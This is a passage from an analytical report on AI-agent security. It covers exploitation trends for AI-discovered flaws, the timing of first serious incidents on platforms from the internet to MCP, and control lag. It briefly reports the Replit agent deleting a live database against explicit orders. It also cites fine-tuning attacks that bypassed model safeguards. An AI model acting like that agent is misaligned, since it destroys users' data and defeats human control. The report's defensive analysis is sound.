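Other sources disagree about whether exploitation rose at all. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that CISA's catalogue showed no increase. But *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports data from Google's threat-intelligence group showing an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose more slowly, from eight a month to 11. If the zero-days are part of the same totals, flaws first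 exploited after disclosure rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Mosk's estimate is least precise for this kind of attack.

Attackers also don't seem to avoid flaws that AI discovers. Garrity counted 1,061 such flaws by mid-2026 and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the overall rate. Only one of the 126 published CVEs that he linked to Anthropic's Glasswing findings was among those 14, but many of the 126 had not been public for long.

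The surge also continued after most of Mosk's measurements ended. His one-month comparison stops with flaws published in August, and his three-month comparisons stop in May or June. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 new CVEs in the first eight months of 2026, so about two-fifths of the year's total as of mid-November came after August.

### Whether defenders can change the delay

The Glasswing results are fairly good evidence that defenders can get vulnerabilities disclosed earlier. Earlier disclosure shortens one part of the time from deployment to incident, but it can make users safer if they install the fix before attackers exploit the vulnerability, so a shorter time to disclosure is not necessarily a warning sign.

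The study can't yet show whether stronger defenders change the time from disclosure to exploitation. Only five of the Glasswing flaws from the launch period were first exploited within the 90 days after disclosure, too few for Mosk to estimate the delay.

Defenders could also make attackers look slower by fixing flaws before they are exploited. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, six of them by the day of disclosure and the others 10, 20, 30 and 40 days later. The median delay is zero. If defenders find and fix three of the six zero-days first, the median for the remaining seven flaws is 10 days, even though attackers are no slower than before.

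Attackers did not have Mythos Preview during the study. In May, Anthropic expected many AI companies to develop similar models soon, and wrote that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Mosk cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, comparable Chinese models would have arrived between August and November 2026, when his data were ending.

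Researchers could repeat the analysis for flaws disclosed after that point and see whether the number exploited within three months rises. But once anyone can use a model this capable, researchers will have no comparison group of firms without access.

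## Histories of earlier platforms from launch to serious incident

Time-to-exploit figures describe known software flaws, but the claim that AI agents will have serious incidents sooner than older technologies did rests mostly on the history of earlier platforms. Each new platform supposedly had its first serious incident sooner after launch than the one before. One reasonable set of dates for six platforms tends to show this pattern, but with another set, the wait gets longer from the internet to containers.

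### One set of dates

The table puts the platforms in order of launch and counts the wait in calendar months. (Containers are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run.)

| Platform | Launch | One million | First serious incident | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | TCP/IP, January 1983 | Connected computers: 1992 | Morris worm, November 1988 | 70 |
| Connected devices | First network camera, 1996 | No reliable count | Mirai attacks, September 2016 | About 240 |
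| Public cloud | Amazon S3, March 2006 | Customers: by November 2014 | Code Spaces, June 2014 | 99 |
| Smartphones | iPhone, June 2007 | Phones sold: September 2007 | DroidDream, March 2011 | 45 |
| Containers | Docker, March 2013 | Downloads: by June 2014 | Tesla, February 2018 | 59 |
| AI agents | MCP, November 2024 | Server downloads: 2025 | Replit deletion, July 2025 | 8 |

The internet has the best records. It runs on TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that lets separate networks exchange data. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set 1 January 1983 as the deadline for every computer on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, to switch to TCP/IP. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the operators disabled the old protocol that day.

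The Morris worm appeared on 2 November 1988. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) describes how it spread by exploiting flaws in two network programs, using trust settings between machines, and guessing passwords. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that it infected up to 6,000 of more than 60,000 computers. The worm disrupted most of the country's major research centres, which lost computing and staff time, but it apparently did no permanent damage.

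The Mirai malware took over cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) dates its appearance to 1 August 2016. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and reached about 600,000 at its peak. The large attacks began in mid-September, and one in October hit Dyn, a company many websites relied on to direct visitors to them.

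The dates for smartphones, cloud and containers are the commonly reported ones and don't come from a measurement study. Code Spaces, a software-hosting company, closed after an intruder deleted most of the data it kept on Amazon's cloud. DroidDream was malicious code in apps on Android's official store. Intruders used an unprotected control panel for Tesla's containers to mine cryptocurrency.

Two of the rows combine different products. The smartphone row starts with the iPhone but ends with an attack on Android. Starting with the first Android phone would shorten the lag from 45 months to 29. The other row combines MCP with Replit's agent, which went on sale two months before MCP came out.

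Starting the clock at a common adoption threshold would not make the platforms comparable either. A million customers of a cloud company and a million downloads of a program represent very different amounts of use. The internet also had its incident long before it reached one million connected computers, or hosts. Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, counted 727,000 hosts in January 1992, and Savetz (1994), in *Number of hosts connected to the Internet, from 1981 through 1994*, lists 1,136,000 for October of that year. The incident therefore came at least 38 months before the threshold, which would make the internet's wait negative.

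### The same platforms with other dates

The internet has several possible launch dates. Engineers began installing the ARPANET in September 1969, and Postel describes it as in regular use by 1971. The World Wide Web followed in August 1991, 33 months after the Morris worm.

An earlier intrusion could also count as the first serious incident, although it affected far fewer machines than the worm did. In *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, Stoll describes an intruder who attacked the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in August 1986 and went on to search databases on military networks. Tracing him took nearly a year.

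For connected devices, Antonakakis and colleagues name two earlier networks of hijacked machines, BASHLITE and Carna, but describe Mirai as the first to become a "high-profile" threat of its kind, a description that depends partly on how well known the threat was. Krebs on Security (2015) links the attacks that took down the PlayStation and Xbox networks at Christmas 2014 to a service built from a few thousand hijacked home routers.

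Here are two more ways to fill in the table.

| Platform | Selection A | Months | Selection B | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | ARPANET (September 1969) to Morris worm | 230 | TCP/IP to Berkeley intruder (August 1986) | 43 |
| Connected devices | First network camera (1996) to Christmas 2014 attacks | 216–227 | Nest thermostat (October 2011) to Mirai | 59 |
| Public cloud | Amazon S3 to Capital One breach (March 2019) | 156 | Amazon EC2 (August 2006) to Sony breach (April 2011) | 56 |
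| Smartphones | iPhone to XcodeGhost (September 2015) | 99 | iPhone to DroidDream | 45 |
| Containers | Docker to Tesla | 59 | Docker to malicious Docker Hub images (May 2018) | 62 |
| AI agents | MCP to Replit deletion | 8 | MCP to Hugging Face break-in (July 2026) | 20 |

In selection A, the wait from launch to serious incident gets shorter with each newer platform. In selection B, it rises from 43 months for the internet to 62 for containers. Connected devices now come after smartphones in order of launch, and the newer platform has the longer wait in nine of the ten pairs among the five older platforms. The exception is cloud and smartphones, where smartphones have the shorter wait.

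An analyst could defend each of these dates separately. The Capital One breach exposed the data of about 100 million people, so an analyst could choose it as an incident on a national scale. XcodeGhost, malicious code that reached Apple's App Store through a tampered copy of Apple's developer software, matches the iPhone's launch with an iPhone incident. In the Sony case, the attacker reportedly used a rented Amazon cloud server to break into the PlayStation Network. But neither selection follows a single rule throughout, and a reader who sees only the finished chart can't tell.

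### One chance in 720

Six waits can come in 720 orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and only one of them declines at every step. If all orders were equally likely, selection A would have had a 1 in 720 chance of arising by luck. This calculation has two faults, which make the evidence weaker than that figure suggests.

The first fault is that AI agents were bound to come last. Because of right truncation, their wait can't yet exceed 25 months, and the shortest wait for any older platform in selection A is 59. That leaves only five platforms whose order could have varied, or one chance in 120. (Truncation affects the others too. A wait of 230 months is possible for the internet but not yet for Docker, which came out 165 months ago.)

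The second fault is that the analyst chose the dates after seeing them. If each of the six platforms has two plausible launch dates and two plausible first incidents, there are four possible waits per platform and 4⁶ = 4,096 possible tables. Even if every wait were drawn at random from the same distribution, each table would have a 1 in 720 chance of showing a perfect decline. On average, about 5.7 of the 4,096 tables would show one, so an analyst who wanted a perfect decline could probably find it.

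An analyst could use the same calculation to argue the opposite, that waits are *lengthening*. In selection B, the newer platform has the shorter wait in at most one pair, and only five of the 120 possible orders of the older platforms (4%) meet that condition.

The pattern in the first table is less extreme. The newer platform has the shorter wait in 12 of the 15 pairs, and random ordering would produce at least 12 such pairs about 7% of the time (49 of 720 orders). Without agents, the count is seven of ten pairs, and random ordering would produce at least seven 24% of the time. Even these figures overstate the evidence for a trend, because the list includes only famous platforms that had famous incidents and leaves out any platform that people used for years without a disaster.

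### How faster adoption shortens the wait

Even if the decline is real, faster adoption alone could have caused it, as in the earlier example with steadily accumulating users. The effect is just as strong when the number of users grows exponentially.

Let each user face the same constant chance *h* of causing or suffering a serious incident in a year of use. The platform starts with *N*₀ users and grows exponentially at rate *g*, so that after *t* years it has *N*₀*e*^(*gt*). The hazard for the whole platform is *h* times the number of users. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative hazard,

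$$H(t)=\int_0^t hN_0e^{gs}\,ds=\frac{hN_0}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right).$$

This is also the expected number of incidents by time *t*. The chance of having had none is *e*^(−*H*), so when *H* reaches 1 there is a 63% chance that at least one has happened. Setting *H* = 1 and solving for *t* gives

$$t=\frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{g}{hN_0}\right).$$

Take a platform that starts with 1,000 users, with one serious incident expected per 100,000 user-years. Then *hN*₀ is 0.01 a year.

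| Growth rate *g* | Users multiply each year by | Years until *H* = 1 | Users at that point | User-years so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 51,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 101,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 201,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 1.2 | 501,000 | 100,000 |

Raising the growth rate from 0.5 to 2 shortens the time to *H* = 1 from 7.9 years to 2.7, although the hazard per user-year is the same. Even if the faster-growing platform's hazard per user-year were ten times lower, it would reach *H* = 1 after 3.8 years, less than half the time the slower one takes.

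Luck also affects the timing. In 95% of cases, the first incident would come between 1.6 and 10.4 years after launch on the slow platform (*g* = 0.5), and between 0.9 and 3.3 years after launch on the fast one (*g* = 2). The ranges overlap, so in a single pair of platforms, the slow one can easily have its first incident sooner after launch than the fast one.

*Agentic AI Security* points out that worms need a dense network to spread, so the assumption of constant hazard may not suit them. If the hazard grows with the number of possible connections, it rises roughly with the square of the number of users, and so at a rate of 2*g*. With the same starting hazard of 0.01 a year, the wait is 4.6 years for *g* = 0.5 and 1.5 years for *g* = 2, so faster adoption still shortens it by about two-thirds.

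### MCP compared with the early internet

MCP has spread quickly enough for this effect to be large. Measured from each protocol's launch, it grew about five times as fast as the internet. Bucknall and colleagues put MCP at more than 70,000 potential servers after about 15 months. Lottor's counts put the internet at 56,000 hosts in October 1988 and 80,000 in January 1989, six years after the switch to TCP/IP. Bucknall and colleagues' own comparison implies that MCP grew roughly fifteen times as fast, because it counts the internet's growth from the start of the ARPANET in 1969, two decades earlier.

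The server count, from Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), also needs correcting. Stein searched public code repositories and a registry of MCP servers and found 73,338 candidates, then removed duplicates, projects that no user had starred, entries that were documentation or unrelated code, and servers that did not clearly describe their tools, leaving 19,388. The internet passed that number in about September 1987, 56 months after TCP/IP, which makes MCP a little less than four times as fast. Some of the discarded servers may be in real use, so the fairest ratio is probably between four and five.

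Later counts are similar in size but measure different things. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a census of 21,643 servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) estimates that more than 21,000 MCP endpoints were reachable over the internet in May 2026, a figure that excludes servers running only on a user's own computer. Of 464 servers that responded in one scan, 193 were unreachable in the next scan about three days later.

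None of these numbers is a count of users. An internet host was a computer, while an MCP server is a program that could be running on thousands of computers or on none. Coding agents now help write MCP servers. Of the servers created in February 2026, 62% showed signs of AI assistance, up from 6% in January 2025. The number of servers could therefore grow much faster than the number of people using them.

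Downloads, a closer measure of use, rose from 80,000 to 14 million in about a year, according to *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of Stein's work. That 175-fold growth gives a *g* of about 5.2, compared with about 0.9 for the internet between January 1983 and the Morris worm. With *hN*₀ set to 0.01 for both, the model gives a wait of 5.1 years for the internet and 1.2 years for MCP. The real values of *hN*₀ are unknown and surely differ, but growth alone could account for a gap about as large as the one between 70 months and 20.

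However, Stein warns against treating downloads as a measure of use. They count installations, mainly by developers trying out tools, and leave out remotely run servers and copies downloaded from private mirrors. He could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures.

His data also give a reason to doubt that the hazard stayed constant. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads for tools that let an agent *act*, for example by editing files or sending email, rose from 27% to 65%. The remaining downloads were for tools that only let it read or analyse. An agent that can delete a database is more dangerous than one that can only read it, so *h* may have risen along with adoption, and measuring the lag in calendar time can't separate the two effects.

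### Exposure before the first serious incident

A better measure is *exposure*, the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. In the model, every platform accumulates 100,000 user-years before *H* reaches 1, however fast it grows. If newer technologies were more dangerous to use, their first serious incidents would tend to come after less exposure.

The early internet is one of the few platforms for which anyone can estimate the host-years of use before a serious incident. Lottor's host counts, assuming exponential growth between them, give about 54,000 host-years from January 1983 to the Morris worm. GAO's rounder figures of 200 hosts in 1982, 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 in early 1989 give nearly 80,000. Lottor describes his counts as minimums, because some sites refused his program's requests and others had never registered all their computers.

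The choice of start date matters much less when the wait is measured by exposure, in host-years, than when it is measured in calendar time. Starting from the ARPANET's installation in 1969 lengthens the calendar wait from 70 months to 230. But the network had only 213 hosts in August 1981. If it had never been larger before then, the earlier start raises exposure by fewer than 3,000 host-years, or about 5%.

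The choice of incident matters more when the lag is measured in host-years than in calendar time. The Berkeley intruder arrived after about 4,800 host-years, one-eleventh of the exposure before the Morris worm, but only about 40% sooner in calendar time. Most of the host-years before the worm accumulated in the last two years.

Analysts would also have to choose what to count, such as users or hosts. GAO cites an estimate of more than half a million internet users in October 1988, or about nine for every host in Lottor's count for that month. For agents, hours of running time or tool calls might make more sense than user-years, because one person can run many agents at once.

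For the other platforms, the data are patchy:

- **Smartphones:** makers published sales figures for years, so analysts can estimate device-years if they assume how long people kept their phones.
- **Public cloud and containers:** companies announce customers, revenue or downloads, but rarely hours of use.
- **Connected devices:** internet-wide scans can count machines, but their addresses keep changing. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, about 90 times the number of devices infected at the peak.
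- **AI agents:** model providers can log tool calls. Public data consist mostly of downloads, plus some use counts from registries.

Even with perfect exposure data, the first incident is only one event, so it gives only a rough estimate of a platform's incident rate. In the constant-hazard model, the exposure before the first incident would differ by a factor of more than 39 between two equally dangerous platforms about one time in 20. An eleven-fold difference between two platforms, like that between the Berkeley intruder and the Morris worm, would therefore be unremarkable. For the same reason, a first incident after 54,000 host-years is compatible with a long-run average of 15,000 to two million host-years per incident.

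Counting all serious incidents and dividing by total exposure would be far more precise, and it would matter much less which incident was chosen as the first.

### Time to prepare

Measuring incidents against exposure can show whether a technology has become more dangerous to use. People who have to respond to incidents also need to know how many months they have to prepare, because training staff, passing laws and building trust between organisations take calendar time, however many people use the technology.

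The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes how slowly emergency response developed after the Morris worm. Researchers were able to stop the worm largely because they knew one another. A permanent emergency response team was officially announced five weeks later, but it began with four part-time workers. It took about 15 years of standards, handbooks and regional agreements to build an international network of such teams. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, much of the world still had no team to call. The essay concludes that the people building a similar network for AI agents won't have almost two decades to do it.

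The model supports the worry behind this, but not any particular deadline. If a response network takes three years to build and work begins at launch, the chance of a serious incident before it is ready is 7% on the slow platform (*g* = 0.5) and 87% on the fast platform (*g* = 2), with the same danger per user. When each platform reaches *H* = 1, the fast one also has four times as many users who could be affected.

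Warnings don't always lead to preparation, though. In January 2015, Brian Krebs wrote on his site, Krebs on Security, that hijacked devices could be used at a moment's notice to knock almost any target offline. The Mirai botnet attacked the site 20 months later.

Planners can also gain time by slowing adoption. On the fast platform, *H* reaches 1 about two years later if the growth rate is halved, and a little over a year later if each year of use is made ten times safer.

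## How long controls take to follow adoption

Slower adoption gives people more time to prepare, but this only helps if they use it to put protections in place. Protections for older internet protocols often took decades to spread. For AI agents, surveys measure the share of organisations with controls on a single date, which isn't enough to work out how far controls lag behind adoption.

### How a constant lag can produce a widening gap

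A control gap, in percentage points, can widen even when the control lag, in years, stays the same.

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. A common equation for this is the logistic curve,

$$A(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-kt}}.$$

Here *A*(*t*) is the share of organisations using the technology, *t* is the number of years since half of them adopted it, and *k* is the growth rate. While the technology is still rare, the number of adopters multiplies by about *e*ᵏ each year.

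Suppose the control follows the same curve *L* years later. The gap is then *A*(*t*) − *A*(*t* − *L*). It is largest at *t* = *L*/2, when the technology is as far above 50% as the control is below it:

$$\text{largest gap}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-kL/2}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{kL/2}}=\tanh\left(\frac{kL}{4}\right).$$

With a lag of two years, the largest gap is 24 points if *k* = 0.5 and 76 points if *k* = 2.

| Years since half had the technology | Slow (*k* = 0.5): technology, control | Gap | Fast (*k* = 2): technology, control | Gap |
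|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27%, 12% | 15 | 2%, 0% | 2 |
| 0 | 50%, 27% | 23 | 50%, 2% | 48 |
| 1 | 62%, 38% | 24 | 88%, 12% | 76 |
| 2 | 73%, 50% | 23 | 98%, 50% | 48 |
| 4 | 88%, 73% | 15 | 100%, 98% | 2 |

The control is exactly two years behind adoption throughout the table. But someone who surveyed the fast technology's users in years 0 and 1 would see the gap grow by 28 points, and might conclude that defenders were slowing down.

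The average organisation also spends two years unprotected in both cases, because the area between the two curves is always *L*. With the fast technology, most organisations are unprotected at the same time, so an attacker has far more targets at once.

### Internet protocols that gained security late

HTTP, the unencrypted predecessor of HTTPS, let anyone on the network between a user and a website read or alter the data passing between them. The browser company Netscape developed a way to encrypt the connection in the 1990s, and HTTPS became a standard in 2000. For years, most sites that used HTTPS handled payments, because the card industry required them to use it. Bucknall and colleagues compare HTTPS with three other protocols that people tried to add to the internet when it was already in use.

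| Protocol | Purpose | Introduced | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts web traffic | 2000 | Default on half of the most popular sites in 2017 |
| IPv6 | Replaces the internet's original address system | 1998 | About 50% of users in 2026 |
| DNSSEC | Verifies the directory that turns website names into addresses | 2005 | Under 10% in 2026 |
| RPKI | Helps networks reject false routing information | No single date | Reached 50% only recently |

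HTTPS therefore took about 17 years to reach half of the most popular sites, and IPv6 took about 28 to reach half of users. (IPv6 mainly provides more addresses, so it is better evidence about upgrades in general than about security.)

These figures count from the date the protected version became available, but the control lag should count from adoption of the technology itself. Every website used HTTP from the start, so if we count from the web's public release in 1991, HTTPS took 26 years instead of 17.

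Cost and difficulty slowed HTTPS more than any missing technology did. A website needed a certificate to prove its identity, and certificates were expensive and hard to install. Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with finally making HTTPS widespread:

- Let's Encrypt, a certificate service, made certificates free and much simpler to set up.
- Browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites.
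- The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

The three changes overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

Another problem with DNSSEC is that an organisation gains little from it until many others adopt it too. Access checks on an MCP server are more like HTTPS, which protects a site's own visitors straight away, because they make the owner's data safer even if no other server has them. This is a reason to expect access checks to spread faster than DNSSEC did.

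Bucknall and colleagues chose these four protocols to illustrate how hard retrofitting is, so we can't use them to estimate how long controls usually take. The internet's switch to TCP/IP went much faster because the network was small and its operators disabled the old protocol.

### How long companies take to patch

Patching offers a closer look at control lag, because security software records when it found a flaw on a machine and when someone fixed it. (How quickly software makers *write* patches is a separate matter, and the Glasswing firms didn't slow down when their disclosures surged.)

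The most quoted figures come from the telecoms company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the 2026 report covers more than 13,000 organisations and puts the median time to fully patch a flaw at 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The report also found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, down from 38%.

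The 32-day median may be the wrong starting point. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, summarised Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025). Its summary gives 32 days only for flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls, which sit between a company's network and the internet, and 38 days for all KEV flaws. The earlier 38% share is for all KEV flaws, while the share for edge devices was 54%. The 2026 comparison therefore seems to use the older share for all KEV flaws but the older median for edge devices alone. Unless Verizon recalculated the older median, the like-for-like rise is from 38 days to 43, or five days instead of 11.

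The 43 days can't be the median for all of the flaws either. Eclypsium quotes the 2026 report as calling it the median time for "full resolution". If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, the median flaw was still open, so 43 days must be the median for the flaws they did fix.

Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with data, also tracked the flaws that nobody fixed. The appendix to its *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) counts each KEV flaw on each machine as one instance and applies survival analysis. Each year in the analysis ends in October.

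| Year | Instances (millions) | Still open 28 days after CISA's listing | Still open after 364 days | Median days from detection to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 | 44.6% | 18.0% | 11 |
| 2023 | 120.8 | 34.8% | 7.3% | 12 |
| 2024 | 295.8 | 27.0% | 5.1% | 9 |
| 2025 | 527.3 | 35.0% | 9.0% | 9 |

Companies improved for two years and then returned to roughly their 2023 level, though Qualys cautions that 2022 was unusual because the catalogue was new. By the end of the observation period, companies had closed 91% of the 2025 instances. This figure is not directly comparable with Verizon's 26%, because a company that patches 950 of its 1,000 affected machines has closed 95% of its instances without fully fixing the flaw.

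*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, argues that companies patched as fast in 2025 as before but had far more to patch. The number of instances to patch grew by 78% in a year, while the median time from detection to fix stayed at nine days. Both the median and the average leave out instances that are still open. The average fell from 32 days to 24 while the share left unfixed rose from 3.6% to 8.9%, and the average will rise again if companies eventually fix those instances.

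Much of the extra delay seems to have come before companies detected the flaws on their machines, when faster patching would not help much. The share of instances still open a week after CISA's listing rose from 60.0% to 68.1%, while the share still open a week after detection rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%.

Abbasi also reports Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, meaning a limit on how fast people can do it. In all four years, about 60% of instances were still open a week after detection. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in this idea. The share open after 28 days fell by 18 points between 2022 and 2024, which suggests that companies could still patch faster, at least within the first month.

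Qualys then compares patching with attacks for 52 well-documented flaws and finds that companies were slower than attackers for 88% of them. For 29 of the 52, attacks had begun by the day of disclosure, so no company could have patched first. Companies were slower for about 17 of the other 23. The test is also harsh because it compares the average company's repair time with the first known attack anywhere. A company that patches after that attack may still patch before anyone attacks it.

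### MCP's controls since launch

The control lag for MCP is the time its maintainers take to add a control to the specification, plus the time thousands of developers then take to use it correctly.

| Date | Months after launch | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | Anthropic releases MCP |
| March 2025 | 4 | The specification adds optional authorisation, so that a server can check what a client may access |
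| September 2025 | 10 | An official registry of servers opens in preview, with moderation by users but no scanning of source code |
| November 2025 | 12 | The specification adopts a new way for clients to register with servers, but keeps the old one as a fallback |
| April 2026 | 17 | Anthropic declines to treat unchecked launch commands as a flaw in the protocol |

MCP's specification gained authorisation four months after the protocol's release, whereas the HTTPS standard came about nine years after the web. But most developers didn't have the expertise to implement authorisation well. In a study cited by Bucknall and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues tested remote servers that had authorisation and found a flaw in the way clients registered in 96.6% of them, such as one that let attackers intercept authorisation codes. If 60% of all remote servers had authorisation and 96.6% of those were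 flawed, only about 2% of all remote servers would have authorisation without such a flaw.

The November 2025 specification moved to a different registration method for this reason. It kept the old method so that existing software would still work, so the flawed version can stay in use for years alongside its replacement. The same problem slowed the internet's upgrades, and it appeared within a year of MCP's launch.

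Anthropic's refusal in April 2026 also involved the disruption of changing software already in use. One proposed fix for the problem OX Security had disclosed was to launch only verified servers. That would have broken every existing server launched this way on the user's own computer until its developer published the required description. MCP already had tens of thousands of servers by then, and each new one makes such a change more disruptive.

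The registry's maintainers left source-code scanning for later. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark shows why scanning each new version could matter. It worked normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, but they don't claim to have shown that there already is one. They call for measurements. The most useful would be the share of MCP servers with working authorisation, measured on several dates.

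Prompt injection has no reliable technical fix yet, so the lag between having a fix and adopting it hasn't begun. But a fix built into the model could spread much faster than HTTPS did, because an AI company can update a model for all its customers at once, while HTTPS needed action by the owner of every website.

### Surveys of organisations that use AI

Most surveys of AI controls come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Proofpoint (2026), a security company, surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries in January 2026 and found that 42% of organisations had experienced an AI-related incident, though incidents that were only "suspicious" also counted.

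*The Governance Gap* (2026), by the investment firm Georgian, reports a survey of 252 technical decision-makers in March and April 2026. Asked which AI-related incidents their organization had experienced in the past 12 months, 55% named at least one. The most common, reported by 40%, was a hallucination (false output from a model) that caused a business error. Only 14% reported a prompt injection or a jailbreak, in which someone gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

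The risk-advisory firm Kroll (2026) puts the share with security incidents involving AI over two years at 76%. The highest figure, 80%, comes from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group behind a security standard for agents. According to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, this is the share of organisations that reported "risky agent behaviors", such as unauthorised access to systems.

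| Source | Event counted | Period | Share | Could it be only suspected, or harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | AI-related incident | Not limited | 42% | Yes, suspected incidents count |
| Georgian | Any of several kinds of AI incident | 12 months | 55% | Yes, the question sets no threshold of harm |
| Kroll | Security incident involving AI applications or models | 2 years | 76% | Yes, the headline figure sets no threshold of harm |
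| AIUC-1 briefing | Risky behaviour by an agent | 2025 | 80% | Yes, risky behaviour need not cause harm |

Much of the difference could come from the questions. If 55% of organisations have an incident in one year, and every organisation faces the same constant risk, then 1 − 0.45² = 80% will have one within two years. That is close to Kroll's 76%, so the two surveys could describe a similar yearly rate even though their headline figures are 21 points apart. (They count different events, so the match may be a coincidence.)

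None of the four shares measures serious incidents. The closest measure is Kroll's separate finding that 27% of organisations had costs above $1 million from AI-related security incidents. That figure covers AI in general, and agents may account for only a small part of it.

Survey figures can also overstate the gap between adoption and controls. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 1,878 IT and security staff for the software company OpenText. According to Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*, 38% said their organisations had fully or partly adopted agentic AI, and 43% said they lacked proper controls for it. The 43% figure also tops a list of reasons for not adopting agents, so at least some of these organisations were waiting for controls before deploying. The two figures therefore don't show how many organisations use agents without proper controls.

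Proofpoint and Georgian both describe the gap between adoption and security as widening. Georgian found that 67% of the companies it rates most advanced in AI said adoption had outpaced their security, and it attributes the gap to those companies' speed. But the share was 65% among the least advanced companies and lowest, at 45%, among those one step above them. That pattern, in a sample of 252 people, is weak evidence that speed is the cause.

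### Calculating a lag from 87% and 63%

Proofpoint found that 87% of organisations had deployed AI assistants beyond a pilot, and that 63% had AI security coverage. The control gap is therefore 24 points. To turn it into a lag, suppose again that both shares follow the same logistic curve, *L* years apart. For each share *p*, the quantity ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] grows by *k* every year, so

$$L=\frac{1}{k}\left[\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13}-\ln\frac{0.63}{0.37}\right]=\frac{1.90-0.53}{k}=\frac{1.37}{k}.$$

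| Growth rate *k* | Implied lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 8 months |
| 5 | 3 months |

The same two percentages are consistent with a lag of three months or of almost three years. Sampling error matters much less because it would change the 1.37 estimate by only about 0.2 either way.

A second survey with the same questions would give the growth rate. If 70% of organisations had assistants in production a year earlier, *k* would be about 1.05 and the lag about 16 months. If only 40% had them, *k* would be 2.3 and the lag about seven months. Georgian is on its third round of surveys and plans to continue, so its series could eventually provide the data for this calculation.

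The choice of technology also makes a large difference to the lag. In Proofpoint's survey, 76% of organisations were piloting or rolling out autonomous agents. Using that share instead of 87% cuts the lag by more than half, to 0.62/*k*.

The choice of control matters even more. Georgian found that 75% of respondents' organisations had human approval gates, where a person must approve an agent's action, but only 29% had policy-as-code, where software enforces the rules. If both controls follow the same adoption curve, policy-as-code trails human approval by 2.0/*k*. Since 94% had at least one guardrail, counting any guardrail as a control would leave almost no gap.

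Survey answers also depend on who responds. In the Ponemon survey, 65% of top executives said their organisation had tools or processes to respond to data leaks and prompt injections, compared with 35% of staff. On the logistic curve, those percentages are 1.24/*k* apart. Asking executives instead of staff could therefore change the estimate by almost as much as the lag calculated from Proofpoint's figures.

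### Controls that exist but may not work

Survey respondents who report having a control may be describing a product that nobody has tested. In Proofpoint's survey, 52% of organisations were not fully confident their controls would detect a compromised AI. Half of the organisations with controls had already had a confirmed or suspected incident.

In the survey, organisations with controls reported incidents more often than those without. Half of the 63% with controls reported an incident, which accounts for about 32 points of the 42% of all organisations that did. The other 10 or so points must come from the 37% without controls, which gives those organisations an incident rate of about 28%.

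The controls probably did not cause the incidents. Organisations that use AI heavily have more chances for something to go wrong and more reason to buy protection. Monitoring tools also reveal incidents that organisations without them never notice, and some organisations may have bought their controls only after an incident.

Kroll found the opposite pattern. Organisations with very low security maturity had an 89% chance of an AI incident, compared with 54% for those with very high maturity. Greater maturity may reduce incidents, but mature organisations could also differ in size, industry or use of AI. Georgian states that its data do not imply a causal link between guardrails and incidents.

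Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford research lab on trustworthy AI, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies yet compare incident rates between organisations with specific technical controls and those with broader governance. In his lab's tests, attacks that retrained a model got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. Both models are old, but most surveys would have counted their built-in safeguards as a control.

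A control can also exist only as an instruction. The Replit agent deleted a live database despite repeated orders to change nothing. A database permission that blocked deletion would not have depended on the agent's obedience. Human approval has a similar weakness if the person approves requests without reading them.

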